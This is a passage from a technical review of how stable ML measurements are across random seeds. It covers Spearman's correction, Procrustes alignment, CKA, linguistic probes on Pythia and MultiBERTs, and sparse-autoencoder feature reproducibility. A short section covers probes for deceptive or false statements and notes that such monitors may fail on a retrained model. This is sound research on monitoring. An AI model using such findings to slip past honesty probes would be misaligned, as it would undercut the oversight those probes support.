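The formula gives 1.18 for a true correlation of 0.9, two-seed reliabilities of 0.5 and c = 0.28, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. It also matches a simulation by Li and Ni, in which c = 0.3 and a single-run reliability of 0.5 inflated a two-seed estimate by 0.15.

### Why separate seeds are only a partial cure

Taking EL2N from one seed and dynamic uncertainty from another removes the noise they share. Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of Spearman's correction is still infinite when the reliabilities are estimated from yet other seeds, which makes errors in the numerator unrelated to errors in the denominator. This holds even when the mean squared error is calculated only over cases in which both estimated reliabilities are positive.

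The squared correction contains the factor 1/ρ̂, where ρ̂ is an estimated reliability. The average of 1/ρ̂ is infinite if the probability that ρ̂ falls in a small interval just above zero is roughly proportional to the interval's width. In that case, ρ̂ is about half as likely to fall between 0.05 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 0.2, but 1/ρ̂ is twice as large there, so both intervals contribute about equally to the average. The interval from 0.025 to 0.05 contributes about the same amount again, as does each of the infinitely many further halvings, so the total is infinite. Using separate seeds doesn't change this, because the argument depends only on the denominator.

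The proof gives little information about how often the problem occurs. If the true reliability is positive, the chance of an estimate near zero falls exponentially with the number of photos, so this chance is negligible with 50,000 photos and a reliability of 0.58. But with 50 photos and a true reliability of 0.1 for a three-run average, the corrected value exceeded 1 in more than 60% of simulations.

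### The gated correction, step by step

Li and Ni propose a procedure that corrects a correlation only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero. The numbers below are for 50 photos and three runs, at a 10% significance level.

1. Compute the observed correlation, if possible with the two scores from different seeds and with further seeds left over for the reliabilities.
2. For each score, compute the ratio MSB/MSW. If the photos did not differ at all, this ratio would exceed 1.36 in only 10% of experiments, so 1.36 is the gate.
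3. If either ratio is at or below the gate, stop. Return the observed correlation unchanged and mark it "declined".
4. Otherwise replace each estimated reliability with an upper confidence bound, u = 1 − (1 − ρ̂)/1.39. With noise that follows a bell curve and is equally strong for all photos, the true reliability lies at or below u with 90% probability.
5. Check whether the noise grows or shrinks with the score. If the rank correlation between a photo's average and its variance is beyond ±0.5, compute a second bound by resampling photos and use the larger of the two.
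6. If the observed correlation and the reliabilities refer to different numbers of runs, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
7. Divide the observed correlation by √(u_X × u_Y), and cut the result off at −1 and 1.

If the observed correlation is 0.4 and both ratios are 2, each estimated reliability is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, and Spearman's correction gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The gated procedure instead uses the upper bounds on the reliabilities, which are both 0.64, and gives 0.4/0.64 = 0.62. It is designed to correct too little rather than too much, and in this setting it multiplies a correlation by at most 2.12.

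In simulations with 500 photos and a reliability of 0.2, the procedure reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With only 50 photos, it made no correction in 87% of runs and did no better overall than the uncorrected correlation. Making no correction is safe, but it can leave the estimate far from the true correlation. When the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.2, the observed correlation averages about 0.16. A competing method, which uses simulation to set a minimum value for the reliabilities, had a lower error in that case (0.29 against 0.42) but a higher one when the true correlation was zero.

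Within the CIFAR-100 classes, the procedure returned values between −1 and 1 in all 100 cases and declined in three. This is limited evidence that the procedure works, because its last step guarantees values in that range. With 500 photos, the upper bounds on moderate reliabilities are only slightly above the estimates. If both reliabilities are estimated at 0.5, using the upper bounds lowers an impossible value of 1.2 only to 1.13, and the cutoff then sets it to exactly 1. Li and Ni use these classes to illustrate the failure and do not offer the results as corrected estimates.

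The real estimate used all 50,000 photos and four seeds. EL2N from seed 2 and dynamic uncertainty from seed 3 had an observed correlation of 0.64, and seeds 0 and 1 supplied the single-run reliabilities. The gated correction raised the correlation to 0.88. Spearman's plain correction, which uses slightly smaller denominators, gave between 0.89 and 0.98 across all 12 possible ways of assigning the four seeds to these roles. A separate method that uses all four seeds at once gave 0.93.

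With so many photos, the gate and the confidence bounds barely affect the answer, so the agreement supports Spearman's idea more than the new safeguards. No one knows the true value, and the 12 results share seeds, so their range is not a margin of error. Still, all 12 suggest that the two scores rank photos much more similarly than a single run of each would indicate. Much of the gap between 0.64 and 1 is seed noise rather than a difference in what the scores measure.

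### Feature coordinates over three seeds

Difficulty scores are comparable between runs because the labels fix which class each output unit stands for. A given coordinate of a hidden layer can represent different features in different runs, since the labels don't determine what it stands for.

Li and Ni measured how well individual feature coordinates agree between training runs, using three ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 with different seeds. For every test image, they recorded the 512 features that feed the output layer. They then computed each coordinate's correlation across images between two seeds, and averaged over the 512 coordinates and the three pairs of seeds. This *per-dimension reliability* was 0.003 on CIFAR-100 and 0.005 on CIFAR-10, so a researcher who compared coordinates directly would conclude that the networks had learned nothing in common.

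Averaging over more seeds would not help. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability from 0.003 to 0.8 would take about 1,330 runs, and even that average would not identify features. If each run assigns its features to the coordinates at random, every coordinate has the same average over runs, so the average of coordinate 17 contains no information about any particular feature.

### Procrustes alignment

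The remedy is orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which allows reflections as well as rotations. Li and Ni carry it out as follows.

1. Put the features of run a in a matrix Z_a with one row per image and one column per coordinate, and do the same for run b with the same images in the same order. Standardize every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Split the images at random into a fitting half and an evaluation half.
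3. On the fitting half, compute M = Z_aᵀZ_b. This 512 × 512 table measures how strongly each coordinate of run a goes with each coordinate of run b.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations or reflections) and S is diagonal with no negative entries.
5. Set R = UVᵀ.
6. On the evaluation half, replace Z_a with Z_aR and compute the per-dimension reliability again.

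The matrix R in step 5 minimizes the squared distance ‖Z_aR − Z_b‖² among all orthogonal matrices. Because R does not change the length of Z_a, expanding the square leaves only one term that depends on R, −2 × trace(RᵀM), where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The best R therefore maximizes trace(RᵀUSVᵀ), which equals trace(S × VᵀRᵀU). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is at most the sum of the entries of S. The trace reaches this maximum when VᵀRᵀU is the identity matrix, which means R = UVᵀ. This procedure would exactly recover the ninety-degree turn of the photo network.

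The evaluation half is essential because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 adjustable numbers. If fitted on too few images, it could match noise and make unrelated features appear to agree. On the evaluation images, the rotation raised reliability from 0.003 to 0.813 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.005 to 0.902 on CIFAR-10. Fitting on 25 to 75% of the images gave reliabilities between 0.807 and 0.817 on CIFAR-100, and changing the reference seed made almost no difference.

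The result does not show whether the runs differ by a general rotation or only by a reordering of the coordinates. A reordering is also an orthogonal map, and the coordinates of a ReLU network can be reordered without changing its output. Li and Ni did not test how much of the gain reordering alone would achieve. They cite earlier work in which units from different runs could only partly be matched one to one, which suggests that reordering would not be enough.

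### Distances and linear CKA

Some quantities, such as the distance between two images' features, need no alignment because rotations do not affect them. Li and Ni computed this distance for random pairs of test images in each run. Across pairs, the distances from two seeds had a correlation of 0.823.

Their other such measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let A and B hold the features of two runs for the same images, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

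CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula has a simple interpretation. Each run defines a table of similarities between images, in which the entry for two images is the dot product of their features. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 if they are proportional. Rotating one run's features leaves its table unchanged because (AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. The value for the three CIFAR-100 networks was 0.852, and for CIFAR-10 it was 0.924.

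Stretching one axis, however, changes CKA. Suppose four images have features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and in a second run the first coordinate is three times as large. Each coordinate has a correlation of 1 between the runs, and dividing one weight of a linear readout by 3 would undo the stretch. But AᵀB has diagonal entries 12 and 4, so CKA is (12² + 4²)/(5.66 × 36.2) = 0.78.

The three figures for CIFAR-100 (0.813, 0.823 and 0.852) measure different things, so their order has no particular meaning. The first two are reliabilities, and the third is CKA, which Li and Ni use as supporting evidence because it cannot be interpreted as a share of variance. All three show strong agreement where the raw coordinates show none, so the low raw value was mostly due to the choice of axes.

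### What alignment repairs and what it leaves

After alignment, researchers can compare features one coordinate at a time and average them across runs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three aligned runs should have a reliability of about 0.93. Researchers could also transfer a probe between runs, since a direction w in run b corresponds to Rw in run a, though Li and Ni did not try this. Alignment does not make the axes meaningful, because it maps every run onto the coordinates of one reference run, which are also arbitrary. If a coordinate seems to detect fur in the reference run, comparing the aligned runs can confirm that they contain the same direction, but not that the direction is a natural unit of the network's computation.

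About 19% of the variance of an average aligned coordinate still differs between seeds. Part of this is probably a real difference in what the networks learned, which no change of axes can remove. Another part may be stretching or shearing, which a rotation can't undo but a more general linear map could. The distinction matters because some uniqueness theorems guarantee agreement only up to an invertible linear map. Li and Ni did not fit such maps, so their experiment does not show how much of the 19% comes from each source. The 19% is also an average over 512 coordinates, some of which may be much less stable than others.

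Alignment also requires running both networks on the same images and keeping the features in matching order. If a laboratory publishes the direction of a probe but not the network or its features, others cannot perform the alignment. The fit may also depend on the kind of images. Both halves came from the same test set, so the experiment does not show that a rotation fitted on CIFAR-100 photos would still match the two networks on medical scans or drawings.

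The feature experiment covers three seeds of one architecture on two related datasets. The size of the coordinate effect could differ in other settings, because it depends on how strongly the architecture favors particular axes. A ResNet-18 cannot produce every rotation of its last features, yet their raw coordinates still had almost no correlation between seeds. Distances and CKA are easy to compute for any networks that process the same inputs, so other researchers could use them to check whether low coordinate agreement in their own models has the same cause.

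## Linguistic probes across fifty language model runs

Retraining an 18-layer image classifier eight times takes little compute, but retraining a language model takes much more, so researchers who probe one often have a single trained network and cannot see what another seed would have given. Two public collections of retrained models help. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, each trained with its own seed. All 25 are the same size, and only five come with checkpoints, copies of the network from different points in training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten seeds at each of five sizes, with 154 checkpoints per run. Its results are the main evidence that probe scores can stay stable when the network itself changes.

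### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

Pythia is a family of language models with public weights and training data. The models predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine training runs to the single existing run at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run lasts 143,000 steps and uses the same collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text.

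The seed sets both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. The software shuffles the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each run gets the same text cut into different sequences. The published probe results can't be used to separate the effects of the initial weights and the data, because both changed between runs. Other researchers could separate them using six additional runs that the group released at 160 million parameters, three that vary only the data and three that vary only the initial weights.

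Each probe predicts one of seven labels for a token: its part of speech (51 categories), its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, its semantic tag (69 categories), the type of name it belongs to (18 categories, such as person or organization), whether it refers to the same thing as another expression, the sentiment of its sentence, or the topic of its document (20 categories). The input is a weighted sum of all the layers, h = Σ αₗhₗ. Training adjusts both the weights α and the probe's weight matrix θ, which turns h into one score per category.

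### A probe's cost in bits

The group reports two numbers for each probe. The first is macro-F1. For a category such as nouns, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of predicted nouns that are nouns and recall R is the share of nouns that the probe labels as nouns. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all categories with equal weight. If 90% of the words are nouns and 10% are verbs, a probe that labels every word a noun has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of 0.47.

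The second number is the codelength, which comes from Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender transmits the probe, then whatever else the receiver needs to recover every label. The total number of bits is

L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y|x)] + KL(β ‖ γ).

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe. Training produces a distribution β over the probe's weights instead of a single value for each, and KL measures how far β departs from a default distribution γ that both sides know in advance. E is the average over β.

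Suppose 1,000 words each need one of two labels. Encoding the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. A probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 reduces this to 152 bits, and if encoding its weights takes 100 bits, the total is 252. A second probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.95, which reduces the labels to 74 bits, but its weights take 400, for a total of 474. The second probe predicts better, but its longer code suggests that it relies on a more complicated rule.

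A weight takes more bits to send the further it lies from the default and the more precisely the sender has to specify it. If the default is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that keeps this distribution takes no bits. A weight with mean 2 takes 3.3 bits if its standard deviation is 0.5, and 5.5 bits if it is 0.1. The probes in the experiments use a different default, which favors weights of zero, but the trade-off is the same.

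Voita and Titov showed why it matters how many bits a probe needs to encode the tags, as well as how accurate it is. They probed an older language model, ELMo, for parts of speech and for a control task in which every word of the vocabulary had a random tag. On the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because a large probe can memorize which word has which tag. But encoding the random tags took 267 kilobits, compared with 163 for the real ones.

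A probe that succeeds by memorizing words would score about equally well on every run, so its stability would not be evidence of what the runs learned. Probes can also do well on some tasks when the network is untrained. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) obtained a macro-F1 above 0.6 for parts of speech and for coreference from BERT networks with random weights. Both groups therefore divide the codelength by the codelength for the same network before training. A ratio of 0.4 means that training reduced the codelength by 60%.

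### Scores from seed to seed

Van der Wal and colleagues found that macro-F1 and the codelength ratio follow similar curves across seeds. Both start to improve around step 1,000 and level off around step 10,000 for most tasks, with exceptions in the smallest models. On semantic tasks, such as recognizing names and sentiment, models above 100 million parameters ended with codelength ratios 5 to 10 percentage points lower than smaller models did. On syntactic tasks, models of every size ended with similar ratios.

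The group shows the standard deviation across the ten seeds as a shaded band around each curve but does not tabulate it, so the evidence for stability is largely visual. The correlations it reports, 0.99 for macro-F1 and 0.98 for the codelength ratio, are between model sizes, not seeds. They also pool all tasks and checkpoints. Because every model improves greatly early in training, these correlations would be high even if the final scores differed noticeably.

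Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had earlier applied the same kind of probe to nine tasks on five of the MultiBERTs seeds, and also saw only minor differences in performance between seeds. BERT and Pythia have different training objectives, so the stability does not seem to be specific to one objective. It is less clear whether it extends to models thousands of times larger.

Measurements of gender bias on the same Pythia runs were much less steady. Van der Wal and colleagues found large variance across seeds on benchmarks that record, for example, how often a model prefers the stereotypical sentence in a pair. They suspect that the benchmarks are unreliable, because they are too small or contain poor test items, and that the runs differ less in bias than their scores do. Splitting a benchmark in half would test this. If the runs that look most biased on one half also look most biased on the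 other, the differences between runs are real. If not, they depend on the choice of items.

### Two runs that went wrong

Seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters were outliers among the fifty runs. The group standardized each run's accuracy on four question-answering and word-prediction tasks against the other seeds of its size, then flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the mean. These two runs were also the only ones with sudden spikes in the training loss.

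With ten runs per size, the rule can flag at most one low run per task, because a second one would raise the standard deviation enough to bring both within the limit. If three or four runs had failed in the same way, the rule might have flagged none of them.

For a second method that does not depend on accuracy, the group computed 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. The normal runs moved through the states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, never made the usual transition to the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state. They deviated from the normal pattern long before their accuracy dropped. The method is still of limited use as an early warning, because a reliable prediction of final accuracy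 needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

The group reports the probe results as averages over seeds, so it is unclear whether these two runs also have unusual probe scores. Anyone measuring stability has to decide whether to count failed runs. These two fail a test of predictive accuracy, so Žliobaitė's definition does not require them to agree with the others. Excluding them is defensible if researchers set the exclusion rule before they look at the measurement.

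### Probe directions in different seeds

A stable score answers only the first of the three questions from the opening section, whether the information is present in every run. For the second, whether it lies in the same direction, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues have the relevant comparison. They treat the columns of a probe's weight matrix as a subspace, the part of the representation where the probe finds its information. For two probes with orthonormal bases Q_A and Q_B, they compute the principal angles

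θᵢ = arccos σᵢ(Q_AᵀQ_B),

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value. An angle of 0° means a shared direction and 90° means a right angle. If each subspace is a single line, the formula gives the ordinary angle between the lines.

| BERT probes for the same task | Typical angle |
|---|---|
| Successive checkpoints of one run, late in training | 5–20° |
| Successive checkpoints of one run, steps 1,000 to 10,000 | about 45° |
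| Same initial weights, slightly different training text | about 60° |
| Same training text, different seeds | above 80° |

BERT's layers have 768 units, and two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically about 88° apart. So probes from different seeds are almost as far apart as random directions, even though they score nearly the same.

The group concludes that a network's initial weights influence what it learns more than small changes in the data do. That may be true, but the same angles could arise if the networks learned the same things and encoded them along different axes. Principal angles are unaffected by mixing a probe's outputs, but they can change when the network's axes change. Two runs from the same initial weights start with matching units and can keep part of that match, which would explain why the angle between them is smaller than the angle between runs from different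 seeds. The comparison did not align the networks, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The raw coordinates of Li and Ni's image classifiers looked just as unrelated until a rotation aligned them.

Another reading from the same probes, the depth at which they find their information, varied little between seeds. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues calculate this depth as the average layer number weighted by the probe's mixing weights α, Σ l × αₗ. Layers have the same order in every run, so the measurement needs no alignment.

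Van der Wal and colleagues also report that the principal angles between successive checkpoints within a run fall to around 20° by the end of training. They base their claim that representations remain similar across seeds on similar scores and learning curves, not on a comparison of directions between seeds.

### Verdicts on single items

On whether each item gets the same value in every run, the closest evidence concerns the models' own answers to multiple-choice questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared these between runs using Cohen's kappa:

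κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds of the same size, but by the end of training the kappa between each run and seed 0 was only about 0.5. With four equally common answers, p_e is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means that the two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

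The runs agreed more earlier in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were barely better than guessing. The group suspects that all the runs started from the same wrong default answers.

These answers come from the language models, not from probes. The group does not report how often the probes agree on individual tokens. On the harder tasks, readers can infer little about this agreement from the scores alone, because two probes that are each right on 60% of items can disagree on as many as 80%.

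### Carrying a probe from one run to another

A direct test would take a probe from run A and apply it to run B after aligning the two runs.

1. Fit a probe on run A. Fit a second one on run A with a fresh sample of labeled texts.
2. Feed a large set of other texts to both networks, and use the activations to fit the Procrustes rotation R that brings A's coordinates onto B's.
3. Turn A's probe direction w into Rᵀw, and apply it to B's activations on texts that played no part so far.
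4. Fit a new probe on run B, and compare its verdicts with those of the transferred probe, text by text.

The two probes from step 1 provide the baseline, because their disagreement is refit noise. Suppose they agree on 96% of the texts, and the transferred and new probes on run B agree on 91%. Retraining and any alignment error then account for roughly 5 points of disagreement. If the run B probes instead agree about as often as the two from run A, the retrained network supports nearly the same classifications, and the large raw angles came from a difference in coordinates between the runs.

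The rotation in step 2 should not depend on the task, because tuning it until one probe works is little different from fitting a new probe. A more convincing test would be to fit a single rotation on ordinary text and use it to transfer the probes for all seven linguistic tasks. Neither van der Wal and colleagues nor Müller-Eberstein and colleagues ran this test, but their checkpoints are public, so others could run it without training another language model.

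The same test matters for probes that detect false or deceptive statements, because a developer may want to keep using a probe after retraining the model. Those probes are often tested on new datasets, but a probe could work on new questions in the same network and still fail on a retrained network, where the axes have changed.

### Three seeds of an honesty probe

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows how much the results of such a probe depend on which steps are rerun with each seed. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of a language model on correct answers and another on plausible but wrong ones, then fitted probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. The study used three seeds for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a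 random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

| Gemma-2-2B | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before fine-tuning | 0.7455 | 0.7201 | 0.7238 |
| AUC after fine-tuning | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Reported gain | 0.2545 | 0.2799 | 0.2762 |
| AUC after fine-tuning, new subject questions | 0.9952 | 0.9944 | 0.9987 |

All three seeds use the same pretrained network, so these numbers don't measure how the results would vary if Google trained Gemma again. Each seed has its own fine-tuning run, but fine-tuning can't explain the differences in the first row, where the network is identical in all three columns. Those differences must come from the measurement, perhaps from the choice of questions or from how the software splits them for training and testing the probe, though Zolfaghari does not specify what the seed changed there.

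Sampling alone could produce a difference of this size. With 500 answers of each kind, an AUC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.016, and the highest and lowest of three independent samples would typically differ by 0.027. The observed difference is 0.025. Overlapping samples would differ less, so this is only a rough check. Since the score after fine-tuning is always 1, all the variation in the reported gain comes from the baseline.

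The perfect scores are weak evidence of a stable honesty direction for another reason. Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could separate those with an AUC of 0.99 or more. This control's results are identical to four decimals for all three Gemma seeds, which suggests that the control ran only once. On reworded versions of the original questions, the honesty probe's AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.57 on every seed, barely above chance.

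### Refitting probes on a fixed network

Voita and Titov isolated refit noise more cleanly by training part-of-speech probes on the same ELMo network with five seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses the order. Codelength clearly separated the layers on all five seeds. In the main experiment it was 85 kilobits for layer 1 and 103 for layer 2, a difference of about a fifth, while the accuracies differed by a fraction of a percentage point. So codelength's advantage probably comes partly from separating the layers more widely, not only from being less noisy.

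Measurement noise can be larger when the probe is itself a deep network. In *From Seeds to Semantics*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. In the version they used, the initial noise determines the final image. They trained classifiers to predict the final image's class from a partly denoised state or from the initial noise. These probes read the image state rather than the diffusion model's hidden activations. For CIFAR-10, each probe was a full ResNet-18.

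The group repeated each probe fit three times, keeping the diffusion model and test images fixed. Across 210 combinations of denoising step and image group on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy had a median of 0.75 percentage points and a maximum of 2.09. For facial attributes such as smiling, the median was 0.78 points and the maximum was 3.51. Each repeat also drew a new training subset, so these figures combine the effects of the data and the probe's random choices.

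The standard deviations here use a divisor of three, the number of fits, instead of the two usual for a sample estimate. With a divisor of two, 0.75 becomes 0.92, which is still small compared with the effects Chen and colleagues report. From the initial noise alone, probes predicted the class with 47.0% accuracy for images a classifier later labeled with high confidence and 18.1% for those it labeled with low confidence. But one group of handwritten digits had a standard deviation of 9 points because training failed for one of the probes, and a median over many conditions hides such failures.

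### The eigengap condition

A researcher might want to know in advance whether a probe will change when someone refits it on new data. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a test based on the matrix Γ = E[hhᵀ], the average product of every pair of coordinates of the representation. Its eigenvectors are directions, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the average squared size of the representation along it. The k directions with the largest eigenvalues form the subspace in which the probe works. Two quantities then matter:

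- the eigengap, λₖ − λₖ₊₁, which separates the last direction inside the subspace from the first one outside it;
- the estimation error Δ, which is the largest amount by which the matrix computed from a sample can differ from Γ along any direction.

According to Huang, the probe is stable if Δ is smaller than the eigengap, because the angle Θ between the true and estimated subspaces satisfies sin Θ ≤ Δ/gap.

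For example, if there are two coordinates, k = 1, and Γ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the gap is 2. If the sample estimate has 0.5 in place of the zeros, Δ is 0.5 and the top direction turns by 13°. The sine of that angle is 0.23, within the limit of 0.25. If the diagonal entries are 2.1 and 1.9, the gap is only 0.2, and the same error turns the direction by 39°. Δ shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so if the gap is halved, the researcher needs about four times as much data to keep the same limit.

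The condition as stated is slightly too loose. Suppose the sample gives 1.8 and 2.2 on the diagonal instead of 3 and 1. Then Δ is 1.2, which is below the gap of 2, but the second direction now has the larger eigenvalue, so the estimated direction is off by 90°. An error of Δ can lower one eigenvalue by Δ and raise the other by Δ, so their order is guaranteed to stay the same only if Δ is less than half the gap. The corresponding bound is sin Θ ≤ 2Δ/gap.

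Nobody knows Γ in practice, so Huang suggests splitting the data in two, computing the matrix on each half, and estimating Δ as half the difference between them. The evidence for the condition comes from synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 points, drawn from bell curves and from distributions with more extreme values. The measured angles stayed within Huang's limit, as expected if random errors rarely take the worst possible form, and the rate of misclassification changed sharply at around 500 points. The paper describes how to apply the test to networks such as BERT but does not report doing so.

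Γ also contains no labels. If the label depends only on the second coordinate, and that coordinate is much smaller than the first, the gap can be very large and the top direction perfectly stable, while a probe that uses only that direction does no better than chance. An ordinary linear probe can use the second coordinate, so its stability depends on more than this gap.

The condition covers only refit noise, because Huang holds the representation fixed. If another seed produces the same representation rotated by a matrix Q, then Γ becomes QΓQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues and gap. Both networks would pass the test with identical values even if their probes were orthogonal.

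## Sparse autoencoder features across seeds

A linguistic probe detects a property that a researcher chose beforehand. Researchers who don't know what to look for often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns without labels to rewrite a network's activations as sums of directions, called features. They then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "legal citations". An SAE is itself a small neural network with random starting weights, so training it with a different seed can produce different features from the same activations.

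### Training a sparse autoencoder

For an activation vector h, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line is the encoder. It gives every feature a coefficient of zero or more, and σ sets most of the coefficients to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_dec, with length 1) by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to minimize

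‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty on z).

In the older design, σ is a ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the coefficients (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activation together, with coefficients 3 and 4, or the third can rebuild it alone, with a coefficient of 5. A TopK SAE with k = 1 must use the third feature. An L1 penalty also favors it, because 5 is less than 3 + 4. Real SAEs have many more features than the activation has coordinates, often 20 times as many, so there are many ways to divide up the same activations almost equally well.

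### Matching the features of two SAEs

Feature 17 of one SAE does not correspond to feature 17 of another, so researchers have to match features before they can compare them. They usually measure similarity by the cosine between two features' decoder directions. They then either match each feature to the most similar one in the other SAE, which can give several features the same partner, or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine.

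For example, let SAE A have two features in a plane, at 0° and 55°, and let SAE B have two at 30° and 90°. Under the best-match rule, both of A's features are matched to B's feature at 30°, with cosines of 0.87 and 0.91. One-to-one matching pairs 0° with 30° and 55° with 90°, for a total of 0.87 + 0.82 = 1.69. The only other one-to-one pairing totals 0.91.

Most studies count a match as the same feature if the cosine is at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46°). The research group EleutherAI chose this value because it excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder directions match different partners. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so a cosine this high almost never occurs by chance. Scores without a threshold, such as the average cosine, need a comparison with chance. According to *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder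 Decoder Reproducibility*, the reconstruction of briefly trained SAEs can seem to have converged while their decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

Published percentages also depend on the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine, the share of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that meets a stricter test on both encoder and decoder directions.

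### Different features from the same data

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses a stricter test. It matches encoder and decoder directions separately, and counts a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. Two such SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, shared only 30%.

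Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature independently had a 42% chance of appearing in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear.

SAEs with smaller dictionaries learn more reproducible features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with 15 features five times and matched 93.3% of the features on average. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched between seeds was 91.8% with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest SAE also allowed twice as many active features. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting stability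 across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss having many local minima. They suggest that TopK makes this worse because a tiny change in the input can switch a feature on or off abruptly. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

### Reappearance over 96 seeds

To find out which features return, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 were active on any token, and trained on one billion tokens in the same order. The group took one SAE as the anchor and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. If X is that count, the estimated reappearance probability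 is

p̂ = X / 95.

A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 SAEs has an estimated match probability of p̂ = 76/95 = 0.80, with a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20/95) = 0.04. A feature with no match in any of them could have a true match probability of up to about 3%.

The average p̂ over all features was about 0.75, so a second SAE contained a match for about three quarters of the anchor's features on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% on Pythia, because the models differ and the test here ignores the encoder. Best-match and one-to-one matching produced nearly identical sets of matched features.

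The group calls a feature unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05 and stable if p̂ is at least 0.95. With 95 comparisons, an unstable feature has at most 4 matches and a stable feature has at least 91.

| GPT-2, layer 7 | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all features | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Tokens on which an average feature is active | 0.18% | 0.44% |
| Descriptions that contain "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
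| Descriptions that contain "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Most features either almost always or almost never reappear, but the remaining 38% lie between the two cutoffs. Given the overall mean of 0.75, their average reappearance probability must be about 0.6.

Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share leveled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. It also varied between settings, from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma-2 2B to 46.8% in a layer of Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 65,536 features. Larger dictionaries did not always have a larger unstable share, and in layer 7 of GPT-2 the share fell as the dictionary grew.

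### What the unstable features respond to

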